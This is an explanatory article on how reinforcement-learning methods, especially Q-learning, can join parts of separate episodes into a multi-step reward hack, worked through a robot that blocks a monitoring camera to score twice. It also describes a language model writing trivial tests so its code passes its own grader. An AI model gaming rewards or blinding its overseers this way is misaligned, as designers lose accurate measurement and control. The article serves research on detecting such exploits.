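# How value learning can join separate episodes into a multi-step exploit

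## How parts of different episodes can add up to an exploit

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called an agent, by reward. After each action the agent takes in its environment, it receives a number as its reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used these methods to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the engineers want, so agents sometimes learn behaviour that earns a lot of reward but that nobody wanted.

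Some learning methods combine events from different attempts and can arrive at a course of action that the agent never carried out from start to finish. Researchers mostly regard this as a strength and try to get more of it, but it can also produce exploits when the reward is faulty. If one attempt contains a harmless-looking preparation, and another contains an undeserved reward that the preparation makes reachable, such a method can learn the two as one plan. The training records may therefore not contain the whole exploit before the agent learns it. They would if the exploit arose by trial and error, as is usually assumed, because the agent would have to carry out the whole trick and be rewarded for it before training made it more common.

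### A robot, two boxes and a camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot on a small grid, a set-up based on a toy model by Stuart Armstrong. The grid holds two boxes and a hole. The designers want the robot to push one box into the hole, and a camera pointed at the hole ends the run as soon as it detects a box going in. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and a penalty of 0.01 on every step to discourage delay.

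The state is the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the robot and the two boxes. An action is one move. A policy is a rule, which may involve chance, for picking an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and its trajectory is the ordered record of its states, actions and rewards. A transition is one step in that record, consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Episodes can start from different states.

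The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. A robot that pushes one box into the hole in ten steps has a return of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts for 0.86. The return, which is the sum of these discounted rewards, can also be written as G(t) = r(t) + γ·G(t+1), the next reward plus the discounted return from the state after it. The methods best known for joining episodes use this second form but replace G(t+1) with an estimate.

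A value estimate is the learner's prediction of the return, either from a state or from a particular action in a state. Value differs from reward. Pushing a box to an odd corner of the grid earns −0.01 like any other step, but the resulting state may have a high value because of what the robot can do from there. Value also depends on the policy. A square next to the hole has a high value if the robot will push the box in, but a very low value if it will wander off.

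### Reward hacking in one step and in several

The robot can get a return above 0.90 by pushing one box into the camera's line of sight, pushing the other into the hole while the view is blocked, and then pushing in the first box as well. If this takes thirty steps, the return is 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. The second box adds 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, so without discounting, blocking the camera gives a higher return whenever the detour adds fewer than a hundred steps. Farquhar and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning learns to block the camera.

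They define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if the designer understood it. Other definitions differ slightly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking as another name for specification gaming and divides it by whether the fault lies in a flawed reward signal or in an environment with too few constraints. The paper calls the boundary between the two fuzzy, and the robot is an example, because the designers could fix the problem either by rewarding only one box or by mounting the camera where no box can block it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement itself, and uses specification gaming for the wider class. The robot's trick counts as reward hacking under all of these definitions, and the disagreement matters little for what follows.

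The distinction between single-step and multi-step reward hacks matters much more. In a single-step reward hack, the agent takes one undesired action and receives a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters the user's opinion and gets a good rating. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy with a high return in which at least two of the steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. The robot's strategy meets this definition because blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, and if the camera can see the hole, it ends the episode after the first box.

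The same paper describes a version with a language model. The model first writes test cases for a programming problem, and a grader scores them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The model then writes code, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the code passes. Correct but trivial tests make the second stage easy, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced such tests, along with code that did badly on a separate, better set of tests. The environment also allows a single-step hack, in which the model writes second-stage code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This hack requires no preparation at the first stage.

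Farquhar and colleagues count a step as ending whenever a reward arrives or the environment responds in a way the policy could take into account. A language model's whole reply can therefore be one step, however long it is, and a hack that looks elaborate to a reader may still be single-step. Agents that use tools over many turns have more room for multi-step hacks, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists multi-step gaming of evaluators among the forms that reward hacking now takes in these agents.

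### The same exploit in two halves

Now suppose that the robot has never performed the whole manoeuvre, but its record contains two relevant episodes. In one, early in training, it moves more or less at random, happens to push a box between the camera and the hole, then wanders until time runs out, for a slightly negative return. The other episode starts from a different layout, with a box already in front of the camera. The robot pushes the free box into the hole, the episode continues, and the robot pushes in the other box too, for a return of nearly 2.

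The setup segment is the part of the first episode that ends with the box in front of the camera. It earns little reward by itself but makes a later gain reachable. The exploit segment is the part where the robot collects the faulty reward, which here happens in the second episode. The junction state is the state that ends the setup segment in one episode and begins the exploit segment in another. In the simplest case, it must be exactly the same state in both episodes, with the robot and both boxes on the same squares. A stitched exploit is a strategy, learned by the agent, that joins a setup segment to an exploit segment even though no sampled episode contained both in sequence.

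A person auditing these records would struggle to spot the exploit, because no episode shows tampering followed by a double reward. In the first episode, the robot looks clumsy and scores poorly. A careful auditor might flag the double reward in the second, but as a fault in the starting layout, since the robot did nothing to the camera in that episode.

"Stitching" is the field's own term and doesn't imply misconduct. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining partial segments of different trajectories into new ones that are not explicitly in the dataset. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, explain it with a maze. No recorded path runs from the start A to the goal D, but a path from A crosses a path to D at a point E, so a learner can follow the first path to E and then the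 second to D. The robot's exploit has the same structure, with a box in front of the camera at E and an undeserved second reward at D.

### Complete returns and borrowed estimates

Whether a learner makes the connection depends first on what it uses as evidence about a state. A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends, then learns from the complete return that followed the state. A bootstrapping method updates one value estimate using another. It adds the reward it has just received to its current estimate for the next state, and moves its estimate for the previous state towards the total. This step-by-step learning is called temporal-difference (TD) learning.

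The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook illustrates the difference between Monte Carlo and TD learning with a commuter who predicts how long the drive home will take. The commuter first expects 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes is still stuck on the highway and now expects to need another 25. A TD learner immediately raises the first prediction towards 50 minutes, while a Monte Carlo learner waits until the commuter is home to change it.

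In an exercise in the chapter, the commuter moves to a new office with a new car park but still joins the highway at the same place. A TD learner already has good estimates from the highway entrance onwards, so it only needs to learn how long the new first stretch takes. It can then predict the whole journey by joining the new beginning to the old ending. This is sensible, and the same thing happens with the robot.

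In the robot's first episode, the moves that put the box in front of the camera led to aimless wandering and a poor return, so a Monte Carlo learner assigns them low values. A bootstrapping learner instead updates the blocking move using its current estimate of the junction state's value. If the second episode has already raised that estimate, the higher value passes back to the blocking move and then to the moves before it. The next section works through this with numbers, which depend on the learner's bootstrapping rule.

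The source of the experience also matters. Some algorithms learn only from episodes the current policy has just generated, then discard them. Others keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they sample repeatedly, so a setup segment from the first hour of training can be combined with an exploit segment from the last. In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed from the start. It may come from human operators or older controllers, and the learner cannot try anything itself.

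If the robot keeps collecting new episodes, stitching soon becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary discovery. Once the robot has learned to score twice from the junction state, the next episode in which it reaches that state by chance from a normal start will contain the whole exploit, and a Monte Carlo learner can learn it like any other success. Stitching is easiest to identify in a fixed dataset, because no episodes are added and an investigator can search them all to determine whether any one contains the whole exploit.

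### What there is to find out

The practical question is whether a given learner, with a given reward and body of experience, can acquire an exploit that no single episode contains.

Whether parts of different episodes can add up to an exploit depends on four things. The first is the update rule, which determines whether an estimate from one episode can affect the evaluation of a move in another. The second is the data, which must contain both segments and some way of connecting them. The third is error in the value estimates. A neural network's estimate for a state is partly a guess based on similar states, so it may predict a reward that does not exist or miss one that does. The fourth is the reward at the junction, which must be real and large enough to make up for any reward lost during the setup. If the designers had rewarded the robot for only one box per episode, the junction state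 would be worth no more than any other state at the same distance from the hole, and there would be no extra value to pass back to earlier moves.

Answering yes to all four questions shows that a stitched exploit is possible in that training run, but not that one has occurred.

Experiments show that learners can stitch together parts of different episodes. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes from one quarter of a board to a neighbouring quarter, then tested them on diagonal transfers, which were not in the training. With a single box, a deep Q-network, which learns by bootstrapping, succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse on the diagonal than on the moves they had trained on. But with four boxes the Q-network's success on the diagonal fell to zero,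 and in a different set of tasks some Monte Carlo methods stitched quite well, so the update rule only imperfectly predicts whether an agent will stitch. None of these tasks had a faulty reward, so the agents were combining experience to do what the experimenters wanted.

Showing that a particular exploit arose by stitching requires evidence from the training run that produced it, and the published multi-step hacks don't provide that evidence. In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues confirm that the models tried strategies involving the multi-step hack during training, so plain reinforcement of a trick the models had already performed is enough to explain what they learned. For the camera and boxes, they mainly used value iteration, which computes values from the rules of the grid and doesn't need recorded episodes.

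## Calculating what each method learns from the same episodes

From the same twenty short episodes, the main value-learning methods learn different answers about whether to block the camera. The calculation uses only addition and averages, and an investigator can repeat it for any training run with few enough states to list.

### The data

This example simplifies the two-box grid of Farquhar and colleagues and uses invented numbers. The robot makes choices in only two states. S is the ordinary starting layout, and J is the junction state, where a box already stands in front of the camera. Each action stands for a series of moves. From S, the robot can block the camera, which gives a reward of −0.1 (ten steps at −0.01 each) and leads to J. It can also push one box into the hole, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. From J, it can idle until time runs out, for a reward of 0, or push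 in both boxes, for a reward of 2. The example ignores all other step penalties and doesn't discount future rewards.

| Number of episodes | Start | Actions | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | S | block the camera, reach J, idle | −0.1, then 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | J | push in both boxes | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | S | push in one box | 1 | 1 |

Blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes would give a return of −0.1 + 2 = 1.9, the highest available from S. None of the twenty episodes contains that sequence.

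Let V(s) be the estimated value of state s, and Q(s, a) the estimated value of taking action a in that state. Pushing one box at S ends the episode immediately, so no later events affect the estimate, and every method learns Q(S, push one) = 1. A learner that picks the action with the higher estimated value will therefore block the camera only if its estimate for blocking is above 1.

### The update rules

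All the methods here move an old estimate part of the way towards a target:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. If the learner goes through the same data many times with a small α, each estimate settles at the average of its targets. The methods differ only in the target they use.

A Monte Carlo method uses the observed return as its target. All nine episodes in which the robot blocked the camera returned −0.1, so Q(S, block) = −0.1. The method gives pushing both boxes at J a value of 2 and idling there a value of 0, so a robot that started at J would push in both boxes. But the value of 2 at J doesn't affect the estimate for blocking the camera at S because, as the textbook's chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* explains, the estimate for one state doesn't build on the estimate for any other.

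The simplest TD method, TD(0), uses the target r + V(next state), where r is the reward just received. Both actions at J end the episode, so V(J) is the average of nine rewards of 0 and one reward of 2, which is 0.2. A Monte Carlo method gives J the same value. The two methods differ only at S, where TD(0) gives blocking a value of −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. TD(0) learns values only for states, not for actions, so this figure comes from looking one step ahead from S.

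The rise from −0.1 to 0.1 shows that TD has joined two episodes, because the extra 0.2 can only have come from the episode that started at J. The rise is small because V(J) predicts what will happen if the robot behaves at J as it did in the data, where it idled nine times out of ten. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) treats this weighting as a source of error when the recorded mix of actions differs from the mix the evaluated policy would produce. Its remedy is importance sampling, which reweights data from one policy to estimate results under another. For a policy that pushes in both boxes at J with probability p, blocking is worth −0.1 + 2p, which exceeds 1 when p is above 0.55. So TD evaluation can also favour the exploit, provided the evaluated policy would usually carry it out.

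Q-learning uses the next reward plus the highest action value in the next state:

target = r + max Q(next state, a), taken over the actions a

At J the highest value is 2, for pushing in both boxes, so Q(S, block) = −0.1 + 2 = 1.9. This is well above 1, so Q-learning chooses the exploit. One recorded success at J is enough, because the maximum does not depend on how often the robot did something worse there. The nine episodes of idling therefore do not change the result, and adding thousands more would not either.

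Bootstrapping doesn't always raise the value of blocking. Sarsa, another TD method, learns action values like Q-learning, but its target uses the value of the action the agent actually took next. In these data the robot idled after every block, so Sarsa's target is −0.1 + Q(J, idle) = −0.1, the same as the Monte Carlo estimate. Expected Sarsa instead averages the next state's action values, weighted by how often a chosen policy would take each action. With the recorded nine-to-one mix, its target is 0.1. If the policy always takes the highest-valued action, Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning and the target is 1.9.

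| Method | Target for blocking at S | Value of blocking | Choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | observed return | −0.1 | push one box |
| Sarsa | −0.1 + Q(J, idle) | −0.1 | push one box |
| TD evaluation of recorded behaviour | −0.1 + V(J) | 0.1 | push one box |
| Q-learning | −0.1 + max Q(J, a) | 1.9 | block the camera |

An investigator who knows only that a training run "used TD learning" therefore can't tell whether the learned value of blocking is −0.1, 0.1 or 1.9. That depends on which action at J the update takes into account and on how many observed rewards the target includes before it switches to an estimate. *More on Temporal-Difference Learning*, a set of lecture slides, describes targets with two or more observed rewards. Two would cover each whole blocking episode here and bring the value back to −0.1.

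Return-conditioned methods, which the next section covers, imitate the actions that preceded a given return instead of learning values this way. In these data, no episode from S returned more than 1.

### The order of the updates

Reaching the value of 1.9 takes more than one sweep through the data. In what Sutton and Barto call batch updating, the learner goes through all the data using its old estimates, applies the changes together, and repeats. Suppose a Q-learner starts with every estimate at 0 and, on each sweep through the twenty episodes, sets each estimate to the average of its targets.

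| After sweep | Q(J, idle) | Q(J, push both) | Q(S, push one) | Q(S, block) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |

In the first sweep, the update for blocking uses the initial estimates at J, which are both 0. After that sweep, all four Q-learning values match the Monte Carlo values. The second sweep repeats the update for blocking with the same nine recorded transitions, but the highest value at J is now 2. The TD estimate for blocking follows the same pattern with smaller values, at −0.1 after one sweep and 0.1 after two.

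Smaller steps make the change more gradual. If each sweep moves the estimates halfway to their targets, the estimated value of blocking is −0.05 after the first sweep, 0.425 after the second and about 0.91 after the third. The estimate for pushing one box is 0.875 after the third sweep, so the preferred action at S changes on that sweep, long before either estimate has converged.

A longer setup takes more sweeps. If the robot needed three separate actions to get from S to J, the value would move back one action per sweep for a learner that updated in this way, and would reach S on the fourth sweep. A learner that updated the transitions nearest the end first could carry the value back to S in one sweep.

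The order of episodes matters most for a learner that uses each transition once and then discards it. If the episode starting at J comes last, a Q-learner with a step size of 1 has already used all nine blocking transitions with a value of 0 for J, so it ends with −0.1 for blocking and pushes one box. If that episode comes first, the next blocking transition sets the value of blocking to 1.9. A replay buffer removes most of this dependence because the learner returns to old transitions after the value of J has risen. Anyone investigating a training run should therefore check whether the learner updated the setup transitions after it had learned the value of J.

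### Models of transitions and averages of returns

Sutton and Barto explain the disagreement between TD and Monte Carlo methods with an even smaller data set. It has eight episodes, two states (A and B) and no actions. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six of them with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

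Everyone would probably agree that the value of B is 3/4, the average return over its eight visits, six of which led to a reward of 1. The value of A is less clear. Batch Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that visited A had a return of 0. Batch TD gives A a value of 3/4, because in that episode A led straight to B, which is worth 3/4.

The Monte Carlo answer has the smallest possible squared error on the recorded returns, which is zero for A. The TD answer would be exactly right if a simple model fitted to the episodes were exactly right. The model uses the observed frequency of each transition as its probability and the average observed reward as its expected reward. Sutton and Barto call the result the certainty-equivalence estimate because it treats the fitted model as certain. TD(0) never builds this model explicitly, but repeated updates on a fixed batch lead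 to the same values.

The camera example works the same way. In the fitted model, blocking at S always leads to J, where the robot idles with probability 0.9 and pushes in both boxes with probability 0.1. The model therefore contains the whole exploit, even though no single episode in the data does. In the model, blocking gives a return of −0.1 with probability 0.9 and 1.9 with probability 0.1, so the TD value is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.1. Q-learning finds the value of the best choices in the same model, so it settles at 1.9.

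Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, describe the difference as one of data format. A Monte Carlo method turns the episodes into pairs of a state and the return that followed it, while TD turns them into separate transitions. The twenty camera episodes become 29 transitions: nine blocks, nine idles, one push of both boxes and ten pushes of a single box. These transitions aren't labeled by episode, so it makes no difference to the learner that the nine blocks and the double push came from different episodes, as long as J is the same state in both.

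Their example is a shop that wants to compare 100 versions of a web page. Visitors see one version at random, a few click through to a shared checkout page, and a few of those buy something. The Monte Carlo estimate for a version is the fraction of its visitors who bought. The TD estimate is the version's click-through rate multiplied by the sale rate among everyone who reached checkout, whichever version they saw. A version with clicks but no sales can therefore have a positive value, as blocking does in the camera example even though it never led to a reward.

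This pooling often makes the estimates much more accurate. In one of Cheikhi and Russo's simulations, with five states at each stage and episodes of 120 steps, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. For the difference in value between two starting states, TD did up to 100 times better. Cheikhi and Russo then varied how soon episodes from different starting states reached a common state. The later the episodes met, the smaller TD's advantage was, and when they met only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates.

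Pooling also relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state depends on that state and not on how the agent reached it. Cheikhi and Russo note that TD is biased if buyers' behaviour at checkout depends strongly on which page they saw before. A robot's records could cause a similar error. Suppose an engineer had switched off the camera in the episode that started at J, and the recorded state didn't show this. The 1.9 would then be wrong, because a robot that blocked the camera itself might not receive the second reward.

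When the Markov property holds, though, Sutton and Barto expect the TD answer to have lower error on future data, even though the Monte Carlo answer fits the existing data better. In the camera example, Q-learning predicts a return of 1.9 from blocking the camera, but each of the nine recorded blocks returned −0.1, so the prediction is too high by 2 every time. The prediction is still accurate, because the robot would receive exactly 1.9 for blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes. The fault is in the reward, but an engineer who compared predictions with recorded returns could easily blame the estimate.

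### What changes when the learner can act

With a fixed data set, the Monte Carlo learner's estimate for blocking never changes, because more passes through the same nine returns give the same average.

Off-policy Monte Carlo control, like Q-learning, estimates the return from taking the best later actions, using data from a different policy. It weights each return by how likely the recorded actions were under the policy it is learning, relative to the policy that collected the data. Once the learned policy chooses to push in both boxes at J, an episode in which the robot idled there has a weight of zero. This excludes all nine blocks, so the method has no returns left from which to estimate the value of blocking. *Monte Carlo Methods* explains that, in general, the method learns only from the tails of episodes, after the last action that the learned policy would not have chosen. The chapter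 suggests that the most important remedy is probably to add TD learning.

The situation changes if the robot goes on collecting episodes, because the Monte Carlo learner already prefers to push in both boxes at J and will usually do so when it next tries blocking. Each complete exploit adds a return of 1.9 to the average for blocking, which still includes the nine old returns of −0.1. After m complete exploits the average is

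(9 × (−0.1) + 1.9 × m) / (9 + m)

After eleven exploits, the average is exactly 1, the same as for pushing one box. The twelfth raises it to about 1.04, and the learner switches to the exploit.

How long this takes depends on exploration. A common rule, ε-greedy, picks the best-valued action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and two actions in each state, the robot blocks the camera in one episode out of twenty. After blocking it, the robot pushes in both boxes nineteen times out of twenty. It occasionally idles instead, which lowers the average, so the learner must block the camera about 13 times before it switches. That takes roughly 270 episodes from S.

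The figure of twelve applies to a learner that averages over all its returns, as the chapter's Monte Carlo ES algorithm does, regardless of which policy the agent was following when it received them. A learner with a constant step size switches sooner because it gives old returns less and less weight. Starting from −0.1, it needs eight complete exploits with a step size of 0.1 and two with a step size of 0.5. A learner that discards old episodes altogether could switch after a single success.

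TD evaluation of all the data needs eleven complete exploits, compared with twelve for Monte Carlo averaging, because the data already include one double push from J. Bootstrapping alone therefore saves only one episode in this example, and almost all of Q-learning's advantage comes from taking the maximum at J.

Monte Carlo learning therefore does not protect against the exploit if the agent keeps exploring. Sutton and Barto note that Monte Carlo ES cannot settle on a suboptimal policy, because a better action would eventually get a higher value estimate and the policy would change. They also note that nobody has formally proved that it converges. The optimal policy is the one that is best under the reward as written, which in the camera example is the exploit.

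Experiments with neural networks also suggest that Monte Carlo learners can cope with rewards that are hard to reach. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili et al., 2018) compared Q-learning that bootstraps after up to twenty steps with a Monte Carlo version that learns from observed rewards over a fixed number of future steps. Both agents gathered their own experience for 60 million steps. The Monte Carlo version scored higher on the Atari game Seaquest, 12,708 against 4,276, and slightly higher in two combat simulations, but it scored lower on Pong, −4.2 against 8.9. In mazes where the agents collected health kits, it did as well as TD even when the rewards were sparse or delayed. In the sparsest maze, an agent moving at random found a kit only once every 6,440 steps on average. TD did better, as in earlier work, when there was no limit on how far ahead the Monte Carlo learner counted rewards. These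 tests measured scores, not stitching, but they are evidence against the idea that a Monte Carlo learner can be relied on not to find an exploit with a delayed reward.

### How often chance produces the exploit

In the small example, each half of the exploit is a single action. Longer sequences show why joining episodes can save so much experience. Suppose the setup and the exploit segment take three actions each, and the agent chooses the right action at each point with probability 0.1. The whole sequence then has probability 0.1⁶, so it appears on average once in a million episodes that start at S. The setup alone has probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If some episodes start at J, the exploit segment also appears on average once in a thousand of those.

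Half the episodes start at S and half at J, so each segment appears once in 2,000 episodes overall. It takes about 3,000 episodes on average for both to appear. A complete exploit appears once in two million. A learner that can join the segments therefore has the data it needs several hundred times sooner than one that needs the whole sequence in a single episode.

All of this saving depends on the agent reaching J without completing the unlikely setup in the same episode, as it does in the episodes that start at J. Without those episodes, the agent could reach J only by completing the setup, so the exploit segment would appear once in a million episodes, always together with the setup. Q-learning would then take just as long as a Monte Carlo method for the agent to reach the faulty reward for the first time.

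Whether that happens depends on where the episodes come from. The assumption that an episode can begin with any state and action is called exploring starts, and *Monte Carlo Methods* warns that it "cannot be relied upon in general", particularly when an agent learns from actual interaction with its environment. It is easy to arrange in a simulator. In its blackjack example, the chapter picks the dealer's card and the player's hand at random. An engineer who randomises the layout of boxes at the start of each episode, perhaps to make the robot more versatile, may likewise put a box in front of the camera without noticing.

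The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Once a Monte Carlo agent has learned the exploit segment from episodes that start at J, it needs only a chance setup to complete the exploit, which happens in about one in a thousand episodes that start at S. But that setup must be a new one, and the agent's old failures still lower its averages. Q-learning can use a setup that the agent performed before it first saw the faulty reward.

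## Methods that imitate high-return episodes, including Decision Transformer

Return-conditioned methods treat reinforcement learning as imitation and don't learn values. A network learns to predict the action an agent took, given the state and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return when running the trained network. The best-known example is Decision Transformer (2021), which uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

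Engineers choose these methods mainly because supervised learning is more stable than bootstrapping with neural networks. The methods also look safer against stitched exploits, and the mathematics partly supports this, because a learner that copies the actions leading to a recorded return should have nothing to copy if no episode contains the exploit. In practice, networks sometimes join episodes anyway, and researchers have spent several years deliberately adding this ability.

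### Asking for a return

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the training objective as a sum over every step of every recorded episode:

loss(π) = −Σ log π(a(t) | s(t), g)

Here a(t) is the action the agent took at step t, s(t) is the state, and g is the return of the episode. The loss is low when the network gives the recorded actions a high probability. The loss has no term that rewards good actions or penalizes bad ones, and an episode that went badly is a correct example of how to get a low return.

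To use the trained network, the user supplies a target return in place of g. The target usually starts at a fixed number and drops by each reward the agent receives, so it represents the return still to come. Decision Transformer also takes earlier states, actions and rewards as input. RvS, a simpler method that uses an ordinary feedforward network, takes only the current state and the target.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction is the recorded frequency of each action among all cases with the same state and return. Let β(a | s) be the probability that the policy that collected the data took action a in state s. The definition of conditional probability then gives

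P(a | s, g) = P(a, g | s) / P(g | s) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The learned policy is this expression with the requested return in place of g. It multiplies the recorded probability of each action in a state by how likely the requested return was after that action, relative to how likely it was from that state overall. An action that never led to the requested return gets a probability of zero, however often the agent took it.

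### The camera example

Nineteen of the twenty episodes in the camera example start at S, and the table shows what each request would produce there.

| Return requested at S | Episodes from S with that return | Probability of blocking | Probability of pushing one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Requesting a return of 1 produces the behaviour the designers wanted. The full exploit would return 1.9, but no episode from S ever returned 1.9, so requesting that return makes the formula 0/0, which is undefined.

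The missing data affect only the first move, though. If the robot did block the camera when the requested return was 1.9, the reward of −0.1 for that move would raise the target to 2. One recorded episode returned 2 from J, and in it the robot pushed in both boxes, so a method that uses only the current state and the target would push in both boxes with probability 1. Decision Transformer also uses the history, which would show that the robot had come from S, and none of the recorded episodes with that history returned 2.

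A network's action at S when someone asks for a return of 1.9 therefore depends on how it extrapolates. If it chose actions in their recorded proportions, it would block the camera 9 times in 19, or 47% of the time. A network without access to the history would then complete the exploit, although no episode contained it.

Adding one complete exploit to the data, an episode in which the robot blocks the camera and then pushes in both boxes, changes the result at S. Blocking now has a recorded probability of 10/20, and one block in ten led to a return of 1.9. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, so a request for 1.9 always produces blocking. The Monte Carlo learner that averaged its returns needed twelve complete exploits before it switched. A real network might learn poorly from one example in twenty-one episodes, but the objective doesn't require the exploit to be common.

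### When the agent gets the return it was asked for

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average return can fall short of the average request. Their Theorem 1 has three conditions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of recorded episodes have exactly the requested return.
- Near-deterministic dynamics: for every state and action, the chance that the reward or the next state differs from its usual value is at most ε.
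- A consistent target: the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and so is the bound. Asking for the best possible return then produces an optimal policy, provided some recorded episodes from each starting state achieved that return. The camera example is deterministic, so asking for a return of 1 at S yields 1. The best possible return from S is 1.9, but α is zero for that return, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

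Even a little randomness can make the bound uninformative. With ten steps, ε at 0.01 and α at 0.1, it allows a shortfall of 12, more than the largest possible return of 10. Some of this weakness comes from the method itself. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 1 − ε, while the other gives 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. With ε at 0.1, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses the second action, for an average of 0.1, because only that action ever produced a return of 1 in the data. For the same reason, a return-conditioned learner would favor a sensor that occasionally gives reward by accident. Q-learning would average the rewards for each action and choose the one that always gives 0.9.

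### Where more data does not help

Another of their examples has the same structure as the robot's exploit, with two steps per episode and three states, s0, s1 and s2. Two processes collect the data. One starts at s0 and picks its first action at random. Half the time it reaches s2, where it always takes the bad action and gets no reward. The other starts at s1, always moves to s2 and takes the good action, for a reward of 1. The test starts at s0, and the best plan is to move to s2 and take the good action.

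All the episodes from s0 returned 0, so there is no data for a requested return of 1. Requesting 0 makes the first move random and then produces the bad action at s2. The only way to succeed is to request 0 at s0 and then 1 at s2, which breaks the rule for updating the target and still works only half the time. Even this fails with Decision Transformer, because no episode from s0 ever earned 1 at s2. Infinite data would not help, because the process that starts at s0 never takes the good action, but Q-learning solves the problem easily.

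Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, trace the failure to the loss of individual rewards from the training data. Return-conditioned training reduces each episode to triples of a state, the return still to come and an action. They construct two environments with different reward functions that yield identical triples. A method given only the triples and the current state must learn the same policy for both, so its return is at least 1/2 below the best possible in at least one of them. This holds even when the dynamics are deterministic and the data include every action in every state.

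Sometimes the data needed exist but are too rare to collect. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic environment in which the first action leads to either a good branch or a poor one. The recorded policy chooses each branch half the time. Each correct move earns a reward of 1 in the good branch and 0.5 in the poor one, but the policy moves correctly only 10% of the time in the good branch, compared with 50% in the poor one. A return of 3 requires three correct moves in the good branch, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or six in the poor branch, with probability 0.5⁶, about 0.016. An agent asked for a return of 3 therefore takes the poor branch about 94% of the time.

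Only a requested return above H/2, which the poor branch cannot produce, would favour the good branch. Returns that high occur in at most one episode in 10^(H/2), so with twenty steps the learner needs about ten billion episodes to see one. A value-learning method needs only the separate transitions, and the first correct move in the good branch appears in one episode in twenty.

### What networks do with a return they have never seen

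Brandfonbrener and colleagues concede that a neural network might extrapolate successfully to a return outside its data. To test this, they used a task in which a simulated point moves around a walled area and is rewarded only at the goal. The easier dataset contained episodes that went up from the start area and others that went from the left side to the goal. The harder one added episodes that went right from the start, so the most common first move led away from the paths to the goal.

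On the easier data, RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely and kept following the recorded path to the top of the area. On the harder data, RvS failed too, and did no better than imitating the highest-return episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the requested return hadn't caused RvS's stitching on the easier data. In their view, RvS had defaulted to the most common behaviour, which happened to lead to a state where the data supported the requested return. TD3+BC, a value-based method whose training includes a term that keeps it close to the recorded actions, also struggled on the harder data.

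If an agent's ordinary behaviour often includes the setup for an exploit, a return-conditioned policy that observes only the current state can perform the setup as part of that behaviour and then collect the faulty reward when conditioned on a high return. This is less likely when the setup is rare.

Zhou and colleagues provide a second test, on simulated robot-arm tasks with two phases. In one task, the arm must open a drawer and then grasp the object inside. Some episodes contain only the first phase, and others start with the drawer already open and contain only the second. The robot gets a reward of 1 only for completing the second phase. A stitched exploit has the same structure, except that its reward is undeserved. The table gives the average success rate over four training runs.

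| Task | Conservative Q-learning | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation | Imitation of model-generated episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object, then place it in a tray | 0.22 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Open a drawer, then grasp the object | 0.11 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Clear a blocked drawer and open it, then grasp the object | 0.34 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

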